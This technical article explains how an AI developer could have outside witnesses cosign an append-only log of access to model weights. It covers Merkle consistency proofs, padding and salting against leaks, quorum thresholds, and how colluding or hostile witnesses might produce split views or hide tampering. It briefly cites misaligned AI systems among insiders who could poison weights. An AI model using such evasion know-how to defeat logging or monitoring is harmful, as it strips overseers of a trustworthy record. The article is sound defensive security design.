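# Choosing independent witnesses for a frontier AI developer's access log

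## What a witness to a weight-access log does

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the state of the art. Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file has the model. The developer can therefore keep an access log, an append-only record of each read, copy or decryption of the weights. A witness is an outside party that countersigns the state of this log at regular intervals, usually without reading the entries, so that the developer cannot later rewrite the record unnoticed. The technique comes from internet security, where engineers use public logs to expose fraudulent versions of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

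### Why log access, and why outsiders would doubt the log

The obvious reason to log access is theft. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on, and the respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance. (Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.) Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry about a less visible attack, in which someone replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned version. They count insiders and misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, since both have direct access to the developer's training infrastructure, and they ask for tamper-proof logging, access controls and insider-threat programmes. After either kind of attack, investigators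 would want to know which account touched the weights, from which machine and when.

Suppose someone copies a model's weights. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the log entry that records the copying, and so can the company's own management if it wants to hide the theft from regulators and customers. Whoever holds the log's signing key can rebuild the whole log without that entry, sign the new version and give an inspector a record with no internal flaws. The key holder can also keep two versions and show a different one to each audience, which engineers call a split view. An inspector who has no earlier copy to compare must rely on the developer's word.

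Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, described both dangers for logs in general and proposed the remedy. The log operator submits each new statement to a diverse group of outsiders, who check it and add their signatures, and nobody accepts a statement with too few signatures. Syta and colleagues compare this advance commitment by the operator to a "Ulysses pact". Their protocol, CoSi, merges thousands of signatures into one of about 100 bytes. Their prototype collected signatures from over 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds, but on a testbed with simulated network delays. The test therefore showed that the protocol is fast enough, but not where anyone would find thousands of independent witnesses.

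A weight-access log would need few enough witnesses that their signatures would not have to be merged. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) dropped merging in *Think Global, Act Local*. In their design, each witness signs separately, and the party relying on the log gathers the signatures and decides how many it needs and from whom. Sigsum, another transparency log, has a variant of witness cosigning built in.

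An AI developer both writes the entries in its access log and runs the log, whereas companies that issue website certificates submit them to logs that others may run. In a draft specification for logs like the developer's, Mih (2026) defines a witness as a party other than the log operator. This definition excludes only the developer, so its suppliers, investors and competitors could all be witnesses.

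### One round, from four entries to seven

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, commonly 32 bytes long. Anyone can compute it, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. The log's entries sit at the bottom of a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out the rules that most such logs follow. The computer puts a byte of value 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a byte of value 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. When a tree has more than one entry, the number of entries in the left branch is the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch holds the rest.

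Say that the log holds four entries: two servers loading a model, an engineer making a backup, and a test job decrypting the weights. Write h1 to h4 for the hashes of the entries and H(x, y) for the hash of a pair. The top of the tree, its root, is then

R4 = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

The developer signs a checkpoint, a short summary that gives the log's name, its size (4) and the root R4. Here "checkpoint" means only this signed summary, not a saved copy of a model, as it often does in machine learning. Each witness has cosigned and stored this checkpoint.

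Three more accesses follow. The first four entries still fill the left branch, so R4 reappears inside the new tree unchanged:

S = H( H(h5, h6), h7 )

R7 = H( R4, S )

The developer signs a new checkpoint with size 7 and root R7 and sends it to each witness with a consistency proof. For sizes 4 and 7, the proof is one hash, S. The witness takes R4 from its own storage, computes H(R4, S) and compares the result with R7. If they match, the first four entries are exactly those it vouched for before. If the developer had deleted the entry for the engineer's backup, the first four entries would no longer hash to R4. The developer would then need a false S for which H(R4, S) still equaled R7, and finding one amounts to breaking the hash function.

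The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. A step from 3 entries to 7 takes four hashes, because three entries do not fill a branch. The proof never needs more hashes than the base-two logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, plus one. For a log of a million entries, that limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, fixes what the witness does with each request and in what order:

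1. It checks the developer's signature against the public key it has on file for that log.
2. It checks that the old size in the request (here 4) is the size it last cosigned. If not, it declines and replies with the size it holds.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, the two root hashes must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
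5. It returns a cosignature that carries the time.

The witness must save a new checkpoint before replying, and it must not handle another request between the check and the save. Otherwise, if the developer sends checkpoints of size 6 and size 7 at the same moment, the witness could check both against its stored checkpoint of size 4, save and sign 7, then overwrite it with 6 and sign that. Its stored checkpoint would no longer cover the seventh entry, so it would later accept a different seventh entry.

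When a proof fails, the witness must not sign, but it may keep the request as possible evidence. The failure could be a software fault. Two checkpoints signed by the developer with the same size but different roots are much harder to explain as a fault, and any third party can check them.

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion specification, defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at the given time, the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen had this root hash. The signature does not certify that the entries are true or that anyone authorised the accesses. The documentation of *Witness* (2025), an open-source program for running witnesses, also allows a new witness to accept the first checkpoint it receives on trust, so a developer that signs up witnesses in its third year of logging gets no assurance from them about the first two.

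### Witnesses, mirrors and monitors

Two other roles are closely related to the witness's. A mirror is a witness that also keeps a full copy of the entries, and a monitor reads the entries and looks for suspicious ones. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles.

| Role | What it sees | What it promises | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | The log's size, root hashes and proofs, and when they arrive | The log has only grown since the last checkpoint it signed | A small server that stores one checkpoint per log |
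| Mirror | Every entry | The same, and that it has saved every entry and can produce it | Storage and bandwidth that grow with the log |
| Monitor | Every entry | No signature; it raises an alarm when something looks wrong | The time of people who know what normal access looks like |

The difference between a witness and a mirror matters most when the developer loses log entries. Suppose the developer reports a theft and adds that a disk failure destroyed entries 5 to 7. The witnesses can prove that the three entries existed, because the developer signed a checkpoint of size 7. If the developer produces substitutes, anyone can check that they do not hash to R7. But the witnesses never had the originals, so they cannot say whose names were in them. A mirror can supply the entries. Under *Transparency Log Mirrors*, the specification for that role, a mirror must not sign a checkpoint until it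 has durably saved every entry up to it. Its signature therefore also shows that the entries were saved, but may take longer to arrive. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, makes the same distinction: a witness that only checks consistency takes few resources to run but does not guarantee that the entries survive.

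The mirror specification is written for mirrors that publish what they hold. That works for website certificates, which are already public, but would work badly for a weight-access log, whose entries would probably name employees, machines and times. A developer would more likely let a mirror keep a sealed or encrypted copy to be opened after an incident. Even a plain witness learns something from the size and timing of checkpoints, which matters if the witness is a rival.

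Monitoring is harder to move outside the company. A website owner can monitor a certificate log because they know which certificates they ordered. Only the developer's staff know whether a copy made at three in the morning was a scheduled backup, so an outside monitor would need job schedules and staff lists, or the right to ask questions. The developer's own security team will probably do most of this reading, with an inspector following later. One monitoring task does suit outsiders, because it requires no access to the log entries. Benjamin and colleagues advise monitors to compare the checkpoints from every witness whose signature counts, because a dishonest operator might show one version of the log to some witnesses and another to the rest. Each witness would then sign in good faith, and only the comparison would reveal the difference.

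### Who checks the cosignatures

Cosignatures protect people only if someone refuses to proceed without them. On the web, that is the browser's job. Laurie and colleagues wrote their specification intending browsers to eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs, and Apple's and Chrome's policies already call for signed log receipts with a certificate. Under the draft by Benjamin and colleagues, browsers would also expect signatures from a required number (a quorum) of outside cosigners.

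No browser checks the entries in a weight-access log, so the developer or its overseers have to appoint a verifier. The most powerful candidate is the system that releases decryption keys. The developer encrypts the stored weights, and a hardened machine holds the key. When a server wants to load the model, the developer first appends the request to the log, say as entry 7, and collects cosignatures on the new checkpoint. It then sends the machine the entry, the cosigned checkpoint and an inclusion proof, which is a list of hashes showing that the entry is in the tree. For entry 7 of 7, the list has two items, H(h5, h6) and R4. The machine hashes the entry to get h7, combines the first item with h7 to get S, combines R4 with S to get R7, and compares R7 with the root in the checkpoint. If the roots match and enough cosignatures are valid, it releases the key, so several outsiders already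 hold a commitment to the record before the server can decrypt the weights.

This design depends on outsiders being able to confirm what software the machine runs, because the developer owns the machine and could reprogram it to skip the check. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights would be a good place for the check, and Gekker and colleagues rank such a module eighth in importance among the things the field still has to develop. The developer also depends on the witnesses' uptime, because a strict machine withholds the key when too few of them respond.

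A board of directors, a regulator or an insurer could also act as verifier. A board could ask for the latest cosigned checkpoint at each meeting. A regulator investigating a theft could recompute the root from the entries it receives and reject them if the result does not match the root the witnesses signed. An insurer could make the same check a condition of paying a claim. These checks would come too late to stop a copy in progress, but the board, regulator and insurer all have leverage that a machine in the developer's own building lacks.

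No arrangement of witnesses and verifiers can reveal an access that was never logged, such as someone copying the decrypted weights directly from the memory of a server that already holds them.

### Practice at AI developers

Researchers have proposed cryptographic ledgers for AI developers, mostly for purposes other than recording access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It proposes a way to detect a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, a frontier developer. The detection scheme depends on complete and unaltered records, so an appendix sketches two Merkle trees that the developer would maintain, an "inference ledger" of the model's inputs and outputs and a "model ledger" of its saved versions. Whenever a server loads a model or handles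 a request, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. Other systems keep the hashes they have seen and periodically check that the ledgers still contain them.

Those other systems do roughly what a witness does. They would hinder an intruder, who would have to compromise many systems at once. But the sketch doesn't require any of them to be outside the company, so they would do little to stop management from hiding an incident.

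*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a design for tamper-evident records across a language model's life cycle, with a small Python library to show that the overhead is modest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. This is meant to let states check each other's training runs, and the paper estimates one to five years for the technique. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lists equating transparent AI with trustworthy AI among common misconceptions, and finds a considerable gap between recording what a model does and having real assurance about it. Its examples are training data and model outputs, but the same limit applies to access logs, since a perfect record that an engineer copied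 the weights doesn't show whether the engineer had a good reason.

As far as public documents show, no frontier developer had disclosed a weight-access log with outside witnesses by early October 2026. A developer could be running one without saying so, but published assessments give little reason to expect it. Banerjee and Aarne describe infrastructure security, which they say includes tamper-proof logging, as significantly underdeveloped. Gekker and colleagues write that private AI labs, like governments and large enterprises, have not yet adopted systematic security practices.

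## What a hostile or rival witness can learn and do

A panel of witnesses could include a competitor, or an honest organisation whose server an attacker has broken into. The developer might not learn of the break-in for months. A cautious design therefore assumes that at least one witness is hostile.

| What a witness can do | What a rival could gain | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Track the log's size and the time of each checkpoint | Early signs of a launch or an outage | Backup schedules and quiet hours |
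| Keep the hashes in consistency proofs | Names of staff and machines, if entries are guessable | Accounts worth attacking |
| Send a malformed reply | Little that a lawful company would risk | A possible way into the developer's network |
| Refuse to sign | A delay at an awkward moment | An excuse for staff to switch the check off |
| Sign a false view, with help from whoever holds the log's key | A hold over the developer it helped | A record without the theft in it |
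| Keep quiet about an inconsistency | Evidence to use later | Time before anyone investigates |
| Raise a false alarm | An embarrassing investigation of a competitor | A distraction |

A witness cannot add or remove an entry by itself, because it never writes to the log and its signature counts only on a checkpoint that the developer's key has already signed. Someone who steals a witness's key gains only the powers in the table.

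### What the log's size gives away

Each request under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* contains the log's old and new sizes, so a witness can subtract to count the accesses in between. Suppose a developer sends a checkpoint every hour, and the log grows by about 400 entries an hour for more than six weeks. Then, one Thursday, it grows from 1,632,000 to 1,641,000 entries in a single hour and keeps growing by about 9,000 an hour for the rest of the day.

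The most likely explanation for a burst of log entries is that many servers are loading a new model, which would put a launch only days away. A rival could bring its own announcement forward. The count alone can't confirm a launch, because re-encrypting the stored weights or moving to a new data centre would also cause a burst. But a witness that had watched two earlier launches would have a good idea of what to look for. A thief would care more about the ordinary weeks. If the log grows by the same few entries at the same time every night, that is probably a backup.

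The checkpoint also includes the log's name. A developer that opens a new log for each model reveals to every witness when it has a new model, and perhaps the model's name. Using one log with a generic name for all models avoids this.

Some messaging services have a similar problem because they keep logs of their users' encryption keys and do not want outsiders to count their users. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, allows these services to add fake entries so that their logs appear to grow at a constant rate. An outside auditor sees the order and approximate time of every change but cannot tell fake changes from real ones. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) also allows such padding where the number of entries is sensitive, but does not specify how to do it.

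The simplest scheme for a weight-access log is to add a fixed number of entries per interval, using dummies to make up the difference. If the number is 10,000 an hour, an ordinary hour has 400 real entries and 9,600 dummies, and a launch hour has 9,000 real entries and 1,000 dummies, but the witness sees 10,000 entries in both. The log gains 87.6 million entries a year, and their 32-byte hashes take up about 2.8 GB. The witness's workload hardly changes.

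The fixed number has to exceed the number of accesses in the busiest hour. If it is 10,000 and there are 12,000 accesses, the developer must either delay 2,000 of them or exceed the fixed number and reveal the surge. Each dummy entry also needs a marker inside it that an inspector can read once the developer opens the entry. The key-release machine must refuse any request that points to a dummy, or someone could load the weights under an entry that records no access.

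Padding also hides the surge from witnesses with a legitimate interest in it, such as a government safety institute, which would have to get that information from the developer another way.

### What the timing gives away

If the developer collects cosignatures each time a server asks for the decryption key, every witness learns the moment of every access. Fixed checkpoint times prevent this but make servers wait for their keys, possibly for an hour if checkpoints are hourly. A checkpoint every ten seconds, always with 32 new entries, would cut the wait to about ten seconds plus the time needed to collect signatures. The log would grow by 11,520 entries an hour, which adds about 3.2 GB of hashes a year. If more than 32 servers asked within the same ten seconds, the rest would have to queue.

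A fixed schedule also helps catch cheating. Mih requires a developer that publishes checkpoints to declare the longest interval between them, so any witness can notice a missing one. A padded log grows at a known rate, so anyone can calculate how large it should be at a given time. A dishonest witness could try to hide everything logged since an old checkpoint by signing that checkpoint again with a new time, but a verifier can reject it because the log size it records is too small for that time.

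No padding scheme hides an interruption. If the developer's logging system fails at two in the afternoon, every witness will know within seconds.

### Recovering an entry from its hash

Mih writes that a checkpoint reveals the log's size and cadence and nothing else. This is true of the checkpoint (apart from the log's name), but the witness also receives consistency proofs, and some of the hashes in them belong to single entries. The IETF's standard for certificate logs, by Laurie and colleagues, includes an example with a seven-entry tree like the one in the previous section. The hash S that took the log from size 4 to size 7 covers three entries at once, but the proof from size 3 to size 7 consists of

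h3, h4, H(h1, h2), S

so the witness receives the separate hashes of entries 3 and 4.

The same thing happens at other sizes. Whenever the old size is an odd number above 1, the proof contains the hashes of the last old entry and the first new one. If the log has grown by one entry, the proof contains that entry's hash. A developer that sent a checkpoint for every access would therefore give each witness the hash of nearly every entry in the log.

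A witness cannot reverse a hash, but it can guess an entry, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Access records are easy to guess. Suppose each entry consists of an account name, a machine name, one of three actions and a time in seconds. With 2,000 accounts, 5,000 machines and the 3,600 seconds of a known hour, there are 108 billion possible entries. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second, a modest rate for a graphics card, can try them all in 108 seconds. The witness would also need to know the format and the names, but a rival that has hired some of the developer's staff may know both. Sigsum hashes what its users submit, partly so that the log operator cannot mine the data, but hashing protects the data only when it is hard to guess.

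The defence is a salt, a random number that the developer adds to each entry before hashing it:

h = H(0, salt, entry)

The 0 is the byte that marks an entry. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard for digital credentials that let holders show some facts and conceal others, uses salts against the same guessing attack. It recommends salts of at least 128 random bits and requires a fresh one for every item. With a 128-bit salt, the computer in the example would need about 10^22 years to check one guess against every possible salt. Fresh salts also let the developer open one entry for an inspector without exposing the neighbouring entries.

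Salts give a dishonest developer a new way to hide something. Without the salt, nobody can recompute the hash, so the developer could delete one salt and blame a faulty disk. The IETF's key-transparency draft treats this property as useful because a service can honour a user's request for erasure by deleting the secret that opens the record. In an access log, an overseer should treat a missing salt as a missing entry, and any mirror should store the salts with the entries.

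A hostile witness can also influence which hashes it receives by lying about the log size it has on record. If a witness's record differs from a request, the witness replies with its recorded size, and the developer's software would normally build a new proof from that size. A witness that falsely claims size 3 receives h3 and h4, and it could collect the log's hashes two at a time by claiming one odd size after another.

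To prevent this, the developer can keep a list of the checkpoints it has sent to each witness and refuse to build a proof from any other size. Padding the log so that it always grows by 32 entries also helps, because every genuine size is then a multiple of 32 and every hash in a genuine proof covers at least 32 entries. A witness that claimed to hold a checkpoint of size 3 would be either faulty or probing.

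### The network connection

In the older design that Sigsum published, witnesses fetched the log's latest state at least once a minute. A developer that copied this would have to let outsiders connect to a machine on its network. Under the current witness protocol, the log connects to the witness instead, so the developer can block all incoming connections and allow outgoing ones only to the witnesses' known addresses. The witness has to accept incoming requests, but the protocol lets it put a relay, called a bastion, in front of the machine that holds its signing key.

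The witness's reply still enters the developer's network, and a malicious reply could exploit a bug in the software that reads it. Sigsum's designers chose very simple formats because complicated parsers give attackers more opportunities. A successful reply under the witness protocol is regular enough for the developer to check against a template. Each of its signature lines contains the witness's name, a four-byte key identifier that the developer can compute in advance, an eight-byte time and the signature. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* fixes the signature's length at 64 bytes for one permitted algorithm and 2,420 for the other, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

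A minimal parser can accept only witness responses of exactly the expected length, plus a plain number in case the witness reports a different log size. This parser should run on a small machine that holds neither the weights nor the log's signing key. The key-release machine never has to contact a witness, because it can check the signatures offline with the witnesses' public keys.

### Refusing to sign

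A witness can ignore a request or send one of the protocol's refusals, such as a reply that it does not recognize the log. The refusals are unsigned, so a developer that complains later has only its own records as evidence.

The harm a witness can do by refusing to sign depends on the key-release machine. If the machine is fail-closed, it blocks access to the weights when too few witnesses sign, so enough refusals on launch day would stop servers from loading the model. According to Sigsum's threat model, denying service is the most an attacker can achieve while the number of bad witnesses stays below the threshold. But a company that sells access to a model could lose money every minute its servers are idle. The developer can protect itself by appointing more witnesses than the machine requires and by setting uptime terms in their contracts.

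An outage also tempts staff to switch the check off, which a thief may be hoping for. Mih points out that entries added after the last witnessed checkpoint are no stronger evidence than an unwitnessed log. Until signing resumes, whoever holds the log's key can rewrite them. An emergency override should therefore need several people's approval, be logged and expire after a fixed time.

### False signatures and silence

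A witness can vouch for a false version of the log only if someone with the developer's key, such as a dishonest developer or a thief who stole it, has signed that version. Möller, an engineer at the Swedish firm Glasklar Teknik, describes a threat model for Sigsum in which the attacker controls the log, its key and a limited number of witnesses. A colluding witness could sign both the true log and a version that omits a theft. A verifier that relied on this witness alone would accept either version, which is the main reason to require signatures from several witnesses.

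Signing both versions is risky for the witness because it leaves proof. The *tlog checkpoint* specification forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. A witness also claims consistency each time it cosigns, so anyone who obtains both versions has signed evidence against both the log and the witness. Because someone has to obtain both, it helps if witnesses keep every checkpoint, not only the latest, as Mih recommends.

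A witness that keeps quiet leaves much less evidence. The witness protocol does not require it to tell anyone about a failed proof. Mih's draft is stricter in that it requires the witness to treat the failure as evidence of tampering and never as an error to retry, but it does not require the witness to report it either. The section of the witness protocol that should explain how monitors can get checkpoints from witnesses is still a placeholder.

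A rival could therefore withhold the evidence until it was most useful. The developer's overseers can make this harder by specifying in the agreement whom a witness must tell and how quickly. They could also require each witness to publish every checkpoint it receives, signed or not, which reveals little if the log is padded. And they could run a test log, send out a checkpoint that contradicts an earlier one, and see who reports it.

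### False alarms

A hostile witness could take a valid request, alter one hash in the proof and publish the result as evidence that the developer tried to rewrite the log's history. The developer's signature covers the checkpoint but not the proof, so the altered request would look as authentic as the original.

A witness's alarm should count only if the witness produces two checkpoints, both signed by the developer's key, that it claims conflict. The developer can answer with a consistency proof between them, which anyone can check. If the developer can't provide one, overseers should treat the alarm as real.

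Journalists may report an accusation before anyone has checked it. The agreement could ask witnesses to take any accusation to a named recipient a day before making it public. The wait has to be short, since a dishonest developer would also benefit from it.

### Why a good witness may be a bad monitor

The defences above are easy to apply because a witness needs to see so little. They do not protect the developer from a monitor, whose job is to read the entries. From a month of readable entries, a rival could work out how many models the developer is testing, which people work on them and how many servers run each one. A thief would learn which accounts can decrypt the weights, which machines hold them and what activity is normal at night.

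Readable entries have already caused problems in certificate logs. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) discusses companies that do not want a public log of their certificates to reveal the addresses of their internal systems. The IETF's key-transparency draft similarly distinguishes two kinds of outside helper. An auditor learns how many changes the log contains and roughly when they happened, but not their contents. A third-party manager, which runs the log on the service's behalf, generally gets all the information the service has, including how often people look up a particular user.

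Adding witnesses makes the record safer because a dishonest developer then needs more accomplices, but each added monitor is another party that could leak the developer's secrets. The developer can replace a bad witness and keep the other signatures. A bad monitor still knows what it has read after it is replaced.

An organisation can be fit to witness a log but unfit to monitor it. A rival developer is the clearest example. If the log is salted and padded, a rival can cosign it while learning almost none of the developer's secrets, but no developer could sensibly show a rival the entries. Conversely, a security firm that earns most of its income from the developer could competently read the entries under a confidentiality agreement, but its cosignature would add little because the developer could put pressure on it.

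A rival should not be a mirror, because a mirror poses nearly the same risk as a monitor, even if it holds only an encrypted copy. It may keep that copy for years, and if the decryption key leaked later, it could read all of it.

When an outsider must read entries, the developer can limit how many. Mih's design lets the developer prove that it has shown every entry between two positions in the log. After a suspected theft, the developer could open the six hours around the event to an inspector and keep the rest of the log sealed.

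If one organisation takes on two roles, verifiers need to know which role it signed in. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a cosigner make further statements, for example that it has also mirrored the log, but each combination of key and signature format must stand for the same set of statements. If the organisation uses a separate key for each role, a verifier that requires three witnesses and one mirror can tell from the key which role a signature represents.

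## How many witnesses must sign

A verifier accepts a checkpoint once k of the n appointed witnesses have cosigned it. The number k is the quorum, so a 3-of-5 rule has k = 3 and n = 5. Some number b of the witnesses may be bad, meaning dishonest, hacked, or honest but running software that has failed. For example, if an operator restores an honest witness's server from last week's backup, the server may sign a second version of this week's log because its stored checkpoint is older than both versions.

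### The thresholds

Suppose a manager who holds the log's signing key wants to load the weights onto an unapproved server without the inspectors finding out. Three of the five witnesses, A, B, C, D and E, must sign each checkpoint. The manager has bribed C, and the other four follow the protocol honestly. The manager signs two versions of the next checkpoint, one with the request and one without it. A and B receive the version with the request, D and E receive the version without it, and C signs both. The key-release machine receives valid cosignatures from A, B and C and releases the key. The inspectors receive valid cosignatures from C, D and E on a log that omits the request.

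An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting versions, and a bad one can sign both. Together the two versions can therefore collect at most (n − b) + 2b = n + b cosignatures, and they need 2k. A split view is possible when

b ≥ 2k − n

If three of five witnesses must sign, the developer needs one bad witness to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. If only two must sign, it needs none, because it can send one version to witnesses A and B and the other to C and D. The quorum must therefore always be more than half of the panel.

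Bad witnesses can also stop the log by refusing to sign. If b of them refuse, n − b remain, and the developer cannot reach the quorum when fewer than k remain:

b ≥ n − k + 1

The remaining threshold is the number of bad witnesses needed to rewrite the log's history. Suppose the log recorded a theft on Tuesday and someone with the signing key wants to remove the entry on Friday. Every honest witness that cosigned a checkpoint covering the entry will reject the new version. If all n cosigned, only bad witnesses will accept it, so the rewrite needs b ≥ k. But if only a quorum of k witnesses saw the entry, the other n − k will sign the rewritten log in good faith, so the bad witnesses only have to supply the other k − (n − k) signatures, and the requirement drops to b ≥ 2k − n again.

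| Rule | Bad witnesses needed for a split view, or to rewrite entries that only a quorum saw | Bad witnesses needed to rewrite entries that all n cosigned | Bad witnesses needed to block | Time without a quorum each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 18 minutes |

The yearly outages are illustrative, calculated on the assumption that every witness is honest, is online 99% of the time, and fails independently of the others.

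A 3-of-5 rule resists blocking well, but one bad witness is enough to make a split view possible, as with 2-of-3. A 3-of-4 rule takes two, so a developer that adds a fifth witness without raising the quorum makes its log easier to split. Requiring one more signature from the same panel raises the split-view threshold by two witnesses and lowers the blocking threshold by one. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 is therefore a good trade for most developers, provided they can accept that any two witnesses could block the log.

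### Withstanding f bad witnesses

Computer scientists have long studied the same problem in groups of machines, some of which may have Byzantine failures, meaning they fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending false messages. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) gives the two usual requirements. Consistency requires any two quorums to share at least one correct member, whichever members are faulty. Availability requires at least one quorum to have no faulty members.

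Let f be the number of bad witnesses that a panel should withstand. Consistency then requires 2k − n ≥ f + 1, and availability requires n − k ≥ f. The availability condition caps k at n − f. Putting that largest value into the consistency condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1

If a panel of exactly 3f + 1 witnesses must tolerate f bad ones, the only quorum that works is k = 2f + 1. That means 3-of-4 for one bad witness, 5-of-7 for two and 7-of-10 for three. A 4-of-5 panel can withstand two bad witnesses trying to create a split view, but only one trying to block a quorum. Syta and colleagues, who designed CoSi for panels of thousands, explain that the 3f + 1 bound exists because a participant can tell different things to different parties.

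Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that with 3f + 1 witnesses, at most f of them bad, 2f + 1 signatures on each of two checkpoints guarantee that at least one honest witness signed both. But if all f bad witnesses refuse to answer, only 2f + 1 are left, so every one of them must be online all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, with seven cooperative witnesses each online 99% of the time, the developer lacks a quorum for about 18 minutes a year. If one witness turns hostile and stops signing, this rises to about 13 hours. If two do, all five others must sign every time, and the developer lacks a quorum for nearly 5% of the year, or 18 days. The panel is still safe from a split view, but the developer should replace a silent witness within days.

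Brief failures matter less because the log can repeat its requests. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated this with a 100-millisecond delay on each message. With an eighth of the witnesses bad and a minimum uptime of 99%, a checkpoint reached its quorum in about half a second. With a quarter of them bad and a minimum uptime of 90%, it took about three seconds because the log had to repeat its requests. Three seconds is tolerable for a server that is about to load a very large file. But real outages tend to last for minutes or hours, and repeating requests does not help until they end.

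### Sending every checkpoint to every witness

A log operator on the Sigsum mailing list described a natural way to keep a log fast. The log asks all witnesses at once, publishes the checkpoint as soon as enough have answered, and skips slow witnesses for one or more of the following rounds. Publishing early is harmless, but skipping witnesses is riskier. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two honest witnesses may never have seen the newest entries, and a single bad witness could then help to rewrite those entries.

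The developer can repair the gap with little work. Each checkpoint covers every earlier entry, so a witness that missed ten checkpoints can catch up by checking one consistency proof and signing the eleventh. A participant in another discussion on the Sigsum mailing list argued that a cosignature matters more because the witness has now seen the entry, and will notice if someone later tries to erase it, than because of what it proves about the log's past.

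A dishonest developer would benefit from witnesses that lag behind, and the developer decides which witnesses to contact. Its overseers could therefore ask once a day for a checkpoint cosigned by all n witnesses. If a cosignature is missing, they should ask that witness whether the developer sent it anything, rather than accept the developer's word that the witness was offline.

### Finding a split view afterwards

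Even a weak quorum leaves evidence of a split view, because each honest witness keeps the version it signed. An overseer can look for a split in four steps:

1. Collect the latest checkpoint from every witness, not only from those that made up the quorum.
2. Sort the checkpoints by log size.
3. Where two checkpoints have the same size, compare their root hashes.
4. Where the sizes differ, ask the developer or a mirror for a consistency proof from the smaller to the larger and check it.

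Checking five witnesses takes at most four comparisons. In the bribery example, A and B hold the version with the request and D and E hold the version without it, so at least one comparison will fail whatever C reports. For every comparison to succeed, all the honest witnesses must hold the same version, so only bad witnesses can have signed the other one. A split view can therefore pass the check only if b ≥ k. Under 3-of-5, one bad witness can create a split view, but hiding it from the check takes three.

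The comparison should cover more than one verifier's panel of witnesses. In the July 2026 draft of Merkle Tree Certificates, Benjamin and colleagues advise monitors to check every cosigner that any supported verifier trusts. If a developer's regulator relies on witnesses A to E and its insurer on D to G, for example, the comparison has to include all seven. Otherwise, the developer could show the regulator one log and the insurer another. According to the draft, the check is efficient because all the checkpoints of an honest log belong to one tree, so a monitor has to read the entries only once.

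Benjamin and colleagues also note that a larger quorum reduces the trust placed in any one cosigner but makes website certificates, which servers send constantly, bigger. A weight-access log hardly has this problem. Even the longer of the two permitted signatures adds only 2,420 bytes to a request, and the key-release machine checks it once before a server loads the model. A developer can justify a small quorum by availability but not by signature size.

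The checkpoints must also be recent. Sigsum's design note *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attacker who keeps a monitor stuck on an old version of the log while verifiers accept newer entries. Nobody has signed anything false, so the monitor cannot later prove misbehaviour. The note proposes adding a time to each checkpoint, so that witnesses can check that it is roughly correct and monitors can check that it is recent. An overseer comparing checkpoints should set an age limit, such as an hour, and investigate any witness whose latest checkpoint is older.

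Comparing checkpoints cannot undo the release of a key. If overseers compare them once a week, a thief may have a week's head start. Hourly comparisons take almost no resources, and overseers can include the key-release machine in them. The machine should store the last checkpoint it accepted and require a consistency proof before accepting the next one. In the bribery example, it would then accept only extensions of the log version that contains the request, which contradicts the version the inspectors saw.

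A split can also happen by accident. A developer that loses part of its log in a crash might rebuild it differently and sign a checkpoint that contradicts an earlier one. Benjamin and colleagues warn that cosigners can then be locked to rival versions, so that nobody can add entries that verifiers will accept. If three of five witnesses hold one version and two hold the other, neither version can get four signatures, so a 4-of-5 log stops permanently. A 3-of-5 log can continue with the first version.

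The draft advises the operator to start a new log and everyone to treat the failure as an incident. It also advises verifiers to accept only a limited set of logs, because monitors cannot watch a log they don't know exists. For a weight-access log, the key-release machine should therefore work from a fixed list of logs, and the developer should need its overseers' approval to add one. Otherwise a developer with something to hide could claim that the log had crashed and start a new one. The new log's first entry should include the last checkpoint that each witness held for the old log.

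### Witnesses under common control

Every threshold so far assumes that witnesses go bad independently. If one owner, funder, supplier or state can direct several witnesses, they are under common control and count as one.

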